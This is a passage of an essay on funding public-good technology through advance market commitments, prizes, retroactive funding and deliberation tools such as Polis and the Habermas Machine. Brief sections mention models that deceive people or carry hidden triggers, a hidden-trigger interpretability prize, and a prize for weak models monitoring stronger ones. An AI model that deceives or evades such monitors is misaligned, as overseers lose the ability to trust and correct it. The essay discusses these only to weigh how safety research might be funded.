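Kremer suggested at the 2024 event that funders choose ambitious targets and set the payout at perhaps a tenth or a fifteenth of the product's value to society, which leaves little danger of overpaying. The auditing tool's $40 million subsidy would have to buy at least $400 million of benefit to meet Kremer's rule, but it would buy only $70 million.

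### The pneumococcal vaccine

In the 2000s, the bacterium pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, according to the World Health Organization. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for a vaccine. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and drug companies were running late-stage trials of vaccines for the strains found in poor countries, so the funders mainly needed to persuade the companies to build enough factories.

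Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the terms in *Advance Market Commitments*. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 15% of that, or 30 million doses a year, for ten years secured 15% of the fund. Gavi paid this share, $225 million, as a top-up on the company's early sales. Averaged over all 300 million doses, the top-up was 75 cents a dose. The company could charge no more than $3.50 a dose, and the countries paid 20 cents of the cost of each dose. The drug companies GSK and Pfizer each signed up for 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later promised more.

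Gavi tied the money to promised supply because a subsidy per dose does not by itself make a monopolist expand capacity. If a fund covers 100 million doses, a company can collect all of the money in ten years with a small factory or in five with one twice the size. When the unspent money earns interest for the company, it loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to build the larger factory.

By early 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. The price had fallen to $2.90, and the newest supplier, the Serum Institute of India, was reportedly offering $2. Poorer countries in the Americas, which were outside the scheme, were paying $12 or more. Coverage in the eligible countries had reached nearly half of all infants by 2018. It would have been higher, but India did not start until 2017, and then only in five states.

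The best estimate is that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, at an initial cost of $83 per year of healthy life. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped to design the AMC, write that "we lack a valid counterfactual", since nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. Some accounts, such as *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, nonetheless credit all 700,000 lives to the AMC.

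They instead compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised by 2018, a little under half the total. If lives saved are proportional to immunisations, the AMC accounts for roughly 300,000 of the 700,000. That would still be an excellent return, but the estimate depends on a comparison with one other vaccine, which had worse shortages. Those shortages may have resulted from the lack of an AMC or from something else. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review of the paper, describes its estimates as back-of-the-envelope calculations and recommends testing how robust they are.

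Kremer acknowledges that critics such as Oxfam think the donors paid too much, and that others think vaccines so close to completion needed less help. Both companies kept supplying vaccines at $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have accepted less than $3.50 from the start.

The designers argue that driving the companies away would have been far worse than overpaying them. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried more than a 1.5% risk of refusal. That assumes donors would otherwise have paid $1,638 for a year of healthy life. If they could have bought one for $150, the threshold rises to 25%. This vaccine cost $83 per year of healthy life, so other bargains probably existed, and the case for the higher price is weaker than the 1.5% figure implies.

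Because the scheme started late, it is decent evidence that an AMC can get factories built but weak evidence that one can lead to an invention, which limits what anyone can conclude about AI. The US government came closer to the original idea in 2020, when it promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine if regulators approved it. But the government was a rich customer buying for its own citizens, and Pfizer could expect many other buyers.

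### Frontier's carbon removal purchases

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for instance by spreading crushed rock on fields or pumping waste plant matter underground. It is a public good, and few people would buy it for themselves. In 2022 the payments company Stripe and several other firms launched Frontier, which promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal by 2030. In June 2026 they and others, including Google and Anthropic, added $915 million, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

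| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed | $925 million | $1.8 billion |
| Tonnes contracted | Nearly 600,000 | 1,835,427 |
| Tonnes delivered | 1,716 | 91,837 |
| Delivered as a share of contracted | 0.3% | 5% |

Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* gives the 2024 tonnages, and Frontier's public dashboard, *Progress*, gives the latest ones. The dashboard also lists contracts worth $679 million, or about $370 a tonne. At that price, the delivered tonnes are worth $34 million, about 2% of the money committed.

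Suppliers removed about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, roughly twice as much as the year before, and Frontier expected more than 50,000 in 2026. Many contracts are not yet due. Frontier (2025) announced one last December that pays the Canadian company NULIFE $44.2 million for 122,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2030. But delivering the remaining tonnes at the past year's pace would take about 25 years, and Frontier warns that some may never arrive.

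Frontier's staff have examined more than 500 companies and negotiated separate contracts with the ones they liked, whereas a textbook AMC offers a fixed subsidy to any company that meets a specification. Anyone copying Frontier would therefore need expert judgement, much as a grantmaker does. Frontier also pays some young companies in advance, which is push funding. All the tonnes delivered by 2024 came from those advance purchases.

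Frontier has no independent customer to provide a market test. Its members pay the whole price, and somebody else will have to take over when they stop. Its new contracts therefore go to projects with a plausible route to government support by the time the contracts end.

Frontier says the carbon removal field has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds since 2022. It deserves some of the credit, particularly for being the first commercial customer for several methods. But according to *Reflecting on Progress*, a review of the market, Microsoft bought about 90% of all carbon removal credits in 2025, so the industry would probably have achieved much of its recent growth without Frontier.

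### What changes when the product is software

Gavi's link between subsidy and capacity is mostly unnecessary for an auditing tool, because its maker can double output by renting more processors, while a vaccine maker would need a new factory. The link would still matter if each audit also needed a human expert. Pricing is harder because a further use of a finished tool costs little, and a charge of $3,000 would shut out a charity that could have run it for $1,000. The contract could require the developer to release the code once the fund is empty, which would make the tool closer to a public good.

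Software also makes fraud easier. The developer could ask a friendly company to buy an audit for $3,000, secretly return the money plus another $1,000, skip the audit and keep $7,000 of the subsidy. Quadratic funding is similarly vulnerable to fake donors. Vaccine orders are harder to fake because health ministries place them and nurses give the injections.

The funder could limit the subsidy to approved buyers and repeat a random sample of audits. Repeating 250 of the 5,000 audits would cost about $250,000 and would almost certainly expose a developer who had faked even 200, but it would not detect real audits that nobody needed.

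The specification may be out of date before anyone meets it. The strains of pneumococcus that mattered in 2007 still mattered ten years later, whereas ARIA, the British research agency, dropped an £18 million award for Safeguarded AI because commercial models were improving so fast. If the auditing tool has a 25% chance of becoming obsolete before it sells, its chance of success falls from 40% to 30%, and the subsidy must rise from $8,000 to about $11,300 an audit. Once the chance of obsolescence passes 29%, the expected benefit is less than $20 million and the tool is not worth building, however it is funded.

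A funder could let the judge update the specification, but this brings back the hold-up problem, because the judge could change the requirements after a developer has spent $20 million. One compromise is to fix the testing method in advance and let the judge change only the agents under test. The tool would still have to find 80% of the planted flaws, but in agents of the kind people were using that year.

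Gavi could rely on established medical regulators to decide which vaccines qualified, and Kremer reports little controversy over the results. AI audits have no equivalent regulators, so the funder would have to set up a judge and persuade developers to trust it.

Deliberation and alignment are harder still to write into a contract. If a funder pays for each dispute that a mediation tool settles, the vendor will look for easy disputes and may press the weaker side to sign. Paying only for agreements that last a year is better, but the vendor waits longer for its money and can still choose the easy cases. For alignment, a funder could pay for a method that reduces deception on a hidden set of tests, but the method might fail on a kind of deception that nobody had thought to test.

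Buyers in an advance market commitment pay part of the price, which is supposed to keep the subsidy from going to products that meet the specification but don't work well. This works for vaccines because health ministries want effective ones, but it works badly for audit tools if the buyer is the company being audited, which may prefer a tool that finds nothing embarrassing. The subsidy should therefore go to buyers that a bad audit would harm, such as insurers, hospitals and government departments.

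### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

The British government has made the only AI purchase commitment on public record that its funder calls an advance market commitment (AMC), and it covers chips designed for inference. The government first promised £100 million as the "first customer" for British chips that met set performance standards. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, it modelled the promise on its purchases of COVID vaccines. In June, DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million, which DSIT expected to award that summer.

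On 6 December, the British government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three AI hardware companies: Lumai (whose servers use light for some of their calculations), Fractile and OLIX. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announces the contracts. The government has not disclosed how it will divide the money, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026). The hardware will go into a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing programme. The contracts are signed, but no researcher is using the chips yet, because the first part of the supercomputer should start work in early 2028, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*.

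The scheme may have little additional effect. The contracts average £49 million per company, but Fractile had just raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Companies with that much money could probably have finished their chips anyway. But the government had announced its plan to buy British chips before June, which may have helped the companies raise some of the money. A working installation in a national supercomputer could also attract other customers.

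The government's investment fund owns shares in both Fractile and OLIX, so the state is now their customer and part-owner. If the chips miss the performance standards, officials will have an awkward choice between enforcing the standards and protecting the investment.

The choice of chips fits a pattern that Kremer and his co-authors predicted. Companies with a product almost ready have the most reason to lobby for an AMC, and politicians like results before they leave office. Chips also suit an AMC because engineers can measure their speed and power use, and nobody can fake a delivery. But chips are private goods with many potential buyers, and the government justifies the purchase mainly by the 450 jobs it expects. Public-good AI benefits only indirectly, when safety researchers or builders of civic tools get time on the new machine.

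Britain's £180 million Sovereign AI procurement scheme offers contracts for new AI products in areas such as health and defence. The first two went to Doubleword and Arondite (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). Unlike an advance market commitment, the scheme lets the government choose the suppliers and makes no standing promise to subsidise every product that qualifies. Suppliers also keep their intellectual property, so a useful tool for the health service could remain closed to everyone else.

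### Proposals for safety tools and verification hardware

As of early December 2026, no government, foundation or company is publicly known to have signed an AMC for AI safety, deliberation tools or checking scientific results. Some people have proposed them, mostly in short pieces. In 2026, some who doubted that grantmakers could keep up with the new money for AI safety suggested an AMC for "infrastructure", such as tools for seeing what happens inside a model, outside audits and secure computing clusters. Donors would top up the price that AI companies paid for the first uses of any tool that met the specification.

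An advance market commitment (AMC) is harder to justify for AI audits than for vaccines. Gavi's AMC subsidised countries that could not afford vaccines, whereas the leading AI companies can easily afford audits. They spend too little on them because most of the benefit goes to other people. A subsidy would help with that, but so would a law requiring audits, which would make the companies pay instead of donors. An AMC makes more sense for tools that poorer users would buy, or as a temporary measure while legislators debate a requirement.

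Verification hardware may be a better candidate. It includes separate devices and features built into chips that let an outsider confirm what a data centre is doing, such as whether it is training a large model in breach of an agreement. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for grant proposals, points out that chips already enforce some rules on their owners. Nvidia, for instance, has limited how fast some of its graphics chips can mine cryptocurrency. A verification device is a physical product, so a funder can count deliveries and hire attackers to test whether it resists tampering.

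IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* argues that many businesses would already want hardware verification devices. AI developers could use them to prove claims about their models without revealing secrets, and customers could confirm that they were getting the model they had paid for. The paper compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. If that demand exists, businesses buying the devices through an AMC could pay part of the price, as Gavi-supported countries did for vaccines. No one will pay for the larger public benefit, making an international agreement on AI enforceable, until governments want to sign one.

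The field may be too young for pull funding. Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on verification technology for international agreements and that only about 15 engineers work on it full time. Milton runs a company that builds such technology, so he has an interest in how it is funded. He wants the government to fund early research, set up a verification team in its AI Security Institute and run joint experiments with other countries, but he does not ask for an AMC. He thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

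That sequence is sensible because Fractile could raise hundreds of millions of pounds from investors while it waited for the government's order, but a team of five engineers with an unproven device could not. Kremer and his co-authors also intend AMCs to supplement grants. A government could first pay for several prototypes, have its own security experts attack them, and use the results to write a specification. It could then promise to buy the first few thousand devices that meet the specification for its own supercomputers, whether or not an international agreement exists by then.

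## Prizes and payment after the result

A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever meets a target, even if nobody wants the result, whereas an advance market commitment pays only for units that somebody buys. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had made its film recommendations 10% more accurate, then never used the full winning system because the gain did not justify the engineering work.

But a prize suits some public goods better, because the sponsor needs no paying customers and can require the winner to publish everything. The developer of the auditing tool has a 40% chance of success, so a $50 million prize would be worth $20 million on average, which is enough to break even, and the tool could be free from the first day.

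### When a prize suits a problem

Oscar Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) that a prize makes most sense when nobody can predict who will succeed. If one team is the obvious choice, a grant is simpler. Judges should also be able to recognise a solution without much work, and publicity should be welcome. People compete for reputation as well as money, so a famous prize can attract more effort than the cash alone would. But publicity can do harm in sensitive fields. For example, a contest to defeat a model's biological safeguards might spread the methods it was meant to expose.

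Prizes also have drawbacks. Entrants work towards the criteria as written, so a badly written rule rewards the wrong work. An expert panel can overrule a bad rule, but then entrants try to impress the panel. Rivals also keep their findings secret, so they duplicate one another's efforts. If a second, equally capable developer also tried to build the auditing tool, each would have only a 32% chance of winning. The prize would have to rise to $62.5 million to attract both, and they would spend some of their combined $40 million on the same work.

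Teams without savings may not be able to enter. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants, and paying for partial results if the winners share them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a $37,500 payment of this kind, made partway through an AI reasoning contest that limits its milestone prizes to open-source entries.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The agency wanted systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals and utilities depend on this software, but few of them pay anyone to check it. Helen Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports $30.5 million in total prize money and 42 entries in the semifinal.

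DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each before its AI Cyber Challenge, so they depended less on their own savings to compete. It later awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final (DARPA, 2024). The top three teams in the August 2025 final won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of $152 a task, excluding the prize money and two years of development. The systems also found unplanted flaws. Engineers later reproduced 27 of these, though some were not security problems.

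A repair can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest's code and records, found that 84% of the winning team's repairs were correct, against 32% for the third-place team. The scoring rules let teams guess with little penalty, since a team that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its score. A maintainer who has to read every proposed repair would have set a much harsher penalty.

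All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA added $1.4 million for teams that integrated the technology into real infrastructure software. But *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Jeff Diecks, 2026) reports that many of the systems were hard to reuse because they depended on the contest's own computing set-up. OSS-CRS, a framework that came out of the contest, lets people run them elsewhere. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts OSS-CRS and one of the finalists' systems, FuzzingBrain, and has accepted a third tool.

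People are still using some of this work. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain's team has since found 62 flaws in 26 programs, and maintainers have fixed 36 of the flaws. The winning team has found 25 more with OSS-CRS, and another finalist has been finding flaws in Linux. That is a good record for a contest that ended more than a year ago, but it covers only three of the seven teams.

General-purpose models may already have overtaken the 2025 systems, but no published test seems to compare them directly. Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists with two simpler repair agents. The finalists fixed 16 flaws that neither simple agent could fix, but they missed nine that at least one simple agent could, mostly because of crashes, time limits and similar engineering problems. Most of the systems call commercial models, so they should improve as the models do, but better models also reduce the need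 for the elaborate software built around the models.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund for open models that can reason mathematically. The fund's website lists a $5 million prize for a publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It also lists smaller prizes for progress towards that goal. Winners must share their work publicly before receiving any prize.

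Numina won the first progress prize in 2024 and released its model, datasets and training scripts, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. A team from Nvidia won the second. Nvidia's *Math Test?* says the team gave its $262,144 prize to charity and the company used data and methods from the entry to train one of its open models. The money can hardly have mattered to Nvidia, so its participation supports Delaney's point about reputation.

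More than 4,000 teams entered the third contest, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026). The largest award, $1.5 million, required a score of 47 out of 50, which nobody reached, according to *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* by Kosuke Nakago (2026), an entrant. NII also says that the contest awarded over $2.5 million. That is hard to reconcile with an unclaimed $1.5 million, so the figure may be the amount on offer.

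Luck decided much of the ranking. Each entry had limited time and received the problems one by one, so a program that risked quick answers sometimes scored very well. If 200 teams each submit a program with a 2% chance of scoring 45, about four will reach that score, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. A steadier program with a higher average score would then lose. Nakago suggests showing all the problems at the start to remove much of the luck. Another entrant's paper, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), found that the underlying model, which OpenAI had already given away, mattered more than anything the entrants built around it.

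General-purpose models have overtaken the early winners. At the July 2026 Olympiad, official graders gave a system built on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues describe the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) and release its models, training data and code. The full run took about 4,800 GPU-hours. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf open-weight model also passed the cutoff at almost no cost.

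There is little reason to maintain Numina's 2024 model now, but its datasets are still useful for training newer models. The prize probably helped somewhat, since Nvidia's Olympiad team included people from the winning 2025 entry. But companies were already competing fiercely at mathematics, and an open model of this standard would very likely exist without XTX's money. It is unclear whether anyone has received or will receive the $5 million.

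The organisers have since chosen a target that companies are less likely to meet without a prize. In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest restricted to fully open model families, including Olmo and Apertus, in which experts will grade the proofs.

### The Vesuvius Challenge

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 burnt a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, and they crumble if anyone tries to unroll them. Since March 2023 the Vesuvius Challenge has paid people to read them from X-ray scans. Entrants write software that traces the rolled layers, and they train models to detect the ink. The challenge's listed awards totalled $2,199,250 by November 2026.

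The 2023 grand prize accounts for $850,000 of that. Three students won $700,000 for recovering more than 2,000 characters, about 5% of one scroll, according to Live Science's *Scroll charred in Mount Vesuvius eruption partially deciphered, earning researchers $700,000 prize*. The organisers had awarded smaller prizes throughout the year for open-source tools and first sightings of letters, so rivals could build on one another's work before the deadline. Each of the three winners had won some of those smaller prizes before they teamed up.

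In June 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge's own team announced the first complete reading of a scroll. People still had to guide the software, and doing that for the whole collection would take too long. The challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* therefore offers $1 million for making another complete scroll readable with no more than eight hours of human input. First place is worth $800,000, according to the challenge's *Open Prizes*.

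Unusually, this contest also pays for upkeep. In October 2026 it made 33 progress awards totalling $40,750, ranging from $20,000 for work on virtual unrolling to $250 for fixing a program on Windows. Contributors therefore keep repairing the tools, but the sponsors are still paying them, and nobody knows what would happen if the payments stopped.

General-purpose models do not appear to have replaced the specialised ones here. Most of the recent entries for the "first letters" prizes use an ink-detection model that one contributor has improved several times. Few companies have a commercial reason to train a model on burnt papyrus, so the prize money probably has more effect here than it did in mathematics.

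### Retroactive funding

A prize sponsor has to describe the desired result in advance. Under retroactive funding, a jury instead reviews finished work and pays people for the work that proved useful. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network built on Ethereum, has run the best-known programme, which rewarded software and other work that the network's users share. The programme is based on the idea that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

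Optimism's first round of retroactive public goods funding, in late 2021, offered $1 million. *RetroPGF Round 1* records that 24 judges funded 58 of 76 nominees, with a median payment of $14,670. The second round, in early 2023, offered 10 million OP, Optimism's own token, and *RetroPGF Round 2* reports that all 195 nominees received some. The judges still had to decide how much each project deserved, but paying every nominee gave weak projects no reason to stay out.

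Optimism's third funding round offered 30 million OP and drew more applications than the judges could handle. In its review of the round, Optimism blamed weak eligibility rules and said that judges chose which applications to read, so projects weren't guaranteed a minimum number of reviews. In the fourth round, judges voted on which measures of impact should count instead of assessing each project. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that 71% of the judges surveyed thought this was more accurate, though their average satisfaction with the results was only 4.8 out of 7. Developers can also see from the published measures which numbers to inflate.

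Optimism's retroactive funding programme allocated over $100 million in its first four rounds, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026). The budget later shrank. Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* recommended cutting it from 16 million OP to at most 5 million, partly because the programme had not yet been shown to be effective in the long term.

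Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) then announced a pause of at least 12 months while the network concentrated on business customers. About 775 million OP was still reserved for the programme, far more than all the rounds had paid out, and Optimism planned to propose other uses for some or all of it. In June 2026 Optimism suspended the Citizens' House, whose members had judged the projects. *Governance Update #12* cites low and falling participation.

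A developer who had built something useful hoping for a 2026 round had no contract to enforce. This is the hold-up problem again, and it is worse than under an AMC because the funder has not promised a price. Retroactive funding can still reward people for work they would have done anyway, but it encourages new work only if developers trust that the jury will still exist later.

One reader of Delaney's essay proposed a version for AI with the dates and sums fixed in advance. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would each award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year, at a total cost of $1 billion. Later juries could reward work that earlier ones had overlooked.

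### A prize for solving alignment

A much larger prize, perhaps billions of dollars, could go to whoever solves the alignment problem. Supporters of large safety prizes expect them to attract founders and engineers who would never apply for a grant. A team with a 2% chance of winning $1 billion has expected winnings of $20 million, so an investor might pay for its research in return for a share of the prize. The prize's funder would not have to choose among hundreds of applicants beforehand, which would ease the shortage of grantmakers.

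Critics of a prize for solving alignment say that nobody can define what would count as winning it. Delaney, who favours prizes for some other safety problems, shares this doubt. One way around the problem is to pay only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees, with high certainty, that alignment is solved.

But even a good panel makes mistakes, and a big prize attracts many submissions. Suppose 300 teams submit methods that do not work, and the panel has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance that it accepts at least one is 95%. If AI companies then relied on that method, the harm would be greater than the loss of $1 billion. A stricter panel would make fewer such mistakes, but it might also reject a method that works, and investors would consider that risk before backing a team.

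Even when a prize has an exact target, it can be unclear who should be paid. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had long offered $1 million. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the institute has not decided who should receive the money, because its rules predate AI. An alignment prize would need rules that settle this in advance, since AI systems will probably do much of the research.

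A prize might also have little effect on the companies best placed to win it, because they are rich and already have their own reasons to work on alignment. Delaney suggests that some safety prizes could exclude work done inside the leading companies, since cash matters more to outsiders. The prize money would then be more likely to prompt work that would not otherwise have happened, but the exclusion would be an odd rule for a prize meant to get the problem solved by anyone who can.

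Delaney expects many incremental advances and doubts that one big prize at the end is the best way to reward them. Narrower problems are easier to specify, though the difficulty varies.

| Field | What a prize could reward | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification hardware | A device that limits a data centre to inference, at a set cost and quality | Judges need skilled attackers to test it |
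| Control of untrusted AI | A weak model that catches a set share of a stronger model's harmful actions, within a computing budget | The test model may misbehave less cleverly than a real one |
| Interpretability | Finding a trigger that the organisers have hidden in a model | The field may soon move on to other methods |
| AI policy | The most useful proposal | Experts disagree about what is useful |

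The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a small interpretability prize, offering $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in an open-weight model they had altered. The organisers knew the answer, so they could easily check entries. Nobody knows the answer in advance for a model that has learned to deceive people by itself, so a method that wins this kind of contest still has to be tested on such models.

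### Whether donors gain by paying later

Delaney also argues that donors whose investments are growing quickly should prefer prizes because they pay later. Suppose a donor's AI shares grow by 30% a year. For the cost of a $10 million grant today, the donor could offer a prize of about $22 million, paid in three years. A team that was sure of winning and could earn only 10% a year on its own money would value that prize at $16.5 million today. By the time the prize is awarded, AI systems might also be able to help judge the entries.

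A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects a higher return than the entrants do. If the team could also earn 30%, perhaps by buying the same shares, the future $22 million would be worth $10 million to it now, and the donor would gain nothing. Many researchers have no savings to invest and would need an investor to pay their salaries for three years. Investors who back risky projects often want returns of 30% or more, so the same problem would often arise.

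The donor also has to make the promise believable. Putting cash in escrow reassures entrants, but the prize then stops growing with the shares. If the donor keeps the shares, they might lose their value in a crash, or the donor might change plans, as Optimism did. If the donor put the shares in escrow, entrants would know that nobody could withdraw the prize, but not what it would be worth when they won it.

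## Tools for deliberation and mediation

Company laboratories, foundations and the European Union have paid for software that helps people work through public disagreements. Their money has produced many prototypes, but much less of it covers the later work of hosting and repairing the software, persuading residents to take part and getting officials to act on the results.

Most of these tools support deliberation, in which people weigh a public question before someone decides it. Mediation between the parties to a dispute has received less attention. Two well-documented systems are Polis, which governments have used for about a decade, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which is still mainly a research result.

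### How Polis works

An organiser starts with a question, such as what to do about traffic on the high street, and a few short statements. Each participant votes agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and can add new statements for others to vote on. Nobody can reply to a statement, which avoids the quarrels that usually start in replies.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis compresses this table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together, then divides the map into opinion groups. The grouping depends only on the votes, not on the wording of the statements. To find common ground, Polis takes the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together.

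Suppose the groups turn out to be 700 drivers and 300 cyclists. If 95% of the drivers and 10% of the cyclists support a call for more parking, it has 69.5% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095. If 65% of each group supports a proposal to limit deliveries to the early morning, it would lose to parking on a simple count, but it scores 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, so it ranks higher as common ground.

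In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to discuss the area's future. They cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements. Each participant voted on an average of about 130 statements, or 3% of the total, so Polis had to identify groups of people with similar views while most of the possible votes were missing. Participants also chose whether to take part, so the size of a group in Polis is weak evidence of its size in the wider population.

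Polis, one of the world's best-known deliberation tools, began as a start-up's product. A nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project, has carried on the open-source work since 2018, according to Participedia's *The Computational Democracy Project* (2023). Cause IQ, which compiles data from American tax filings, reports that Polis has had more than 250,000 participants. It lists the nonprofit's staff as two people and its 2022 expenses as $352,784, which is less than the average grant from the AI Safety Fund.

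The Computational Democracy Project earns money by advising clients, running whole consultations for them and helping them install Polis on their own machines. Clients can also pay for features they need, such as better access for disabled users. Everyone else then gets these features free, so clients can free-ride on one another.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry entry *The Computational Democracy Project*, last reviewed in January 2026, lists Polis as a verified digital public good. Polis could qualify while AI systems were still waiting for recognition because the alliance classes it as software.

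### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine uses what participants write as well as how they vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.

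The system then uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election. Suppose there are three drafts and five participants. Two participants would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and the fifth would rank them B, A, C. Draft B is the first choice of only one person, but it beats both A and C head-to-head, by three votes to two each time. The voting method therefore picks B, the compromise.

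The participants read the winning statement and write criticisms of it. The first model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the system holds another election. In the experiments, people also ranked several leading drafts themselves. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

DeepMind researchers published the main study of AI mediation in *Science* in 2024. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports 5,700 British participants. Huxley's *Habermas's Machine* says that people preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and that groups ended up less divided than they started. The AI took seconds, while the humans took several minutes. But the humans were playing the part of mediator, so the study does not show that the AI would outperform a professional.

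The first statements gave minority views weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave them more. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* relays the likely explanation that people in the minority had more to criticise in the first statement. It also reports that the main results held up in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Whether minorities should get extra weight is a political question that a city using the machine would have to answer openly.

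Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy that DeepMind built into the system. The participants never talk to each other, so they may learn what the group can accept without learning why anyone disagrees. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for winning endorsement could produce short, bland statements when thousands of people take part.

The volunteers in the experiments also had little to lose by accepting a statement about the voting age. A real dispute, such as one between a landowner and neighbours over a planning application, is harder because the parties have money at stake and reasons to bluff. They need to bargain over terms, often in confidence, and to know that the other side will keep its word. The Habermas Machine could help a human mediator draft a proposal, as Tessler and colleagues suggest, but nobody has shown that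 it can settle such a case.

### Where the money stops

DeepMind supported the Habermas Machine up to publication. The researchers put their questions and data online, and anyone can build a similar system from commercial chatbots, though it might be worse. In the original tests, a small, dated model that DeepMind had trained on people's rankings predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model. Today's models may have closed that gap. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public record of a government using the machine to inform a decision.

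Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on social problems online, went further with Sensemaker, which uses Google's Gemini models to sort statements into topics and summarise where people agree and disagree. Jigsaw has used it on the results of at least one real consultation, in Bowling Green. The code is free, but Jigsaw's *Sensemaking tools* tells developers to expect to do their own implementation, customisation and "ongoing support", so a county with no programmers would still have most of the work to do. In a later version of the page, Jigsaw calls the software a proof of concept.

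In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The teams built prototypes within a few months, and researchers have continued to work on some of the ideas, including a method for choosing a short list of statements that represents the views of a whole population. OpenAI set up a team to build on the results and in 2025 surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave. None of the ten prototypes is publicly known to have become a permanent part of how OpenAI makes decisions.

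The Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that helps start new organisations, funded work at an even earlier stage. Its 2025 *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, and fellows built prototypes for helping people reason and coordinate. The foundation said it might support some of them afterwards. According to a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's help, but further fellowships were uncertain. Such fellowships are a sensible and inexpensive way to find out which ideas deserve more money, provided a funder is able to supply it.

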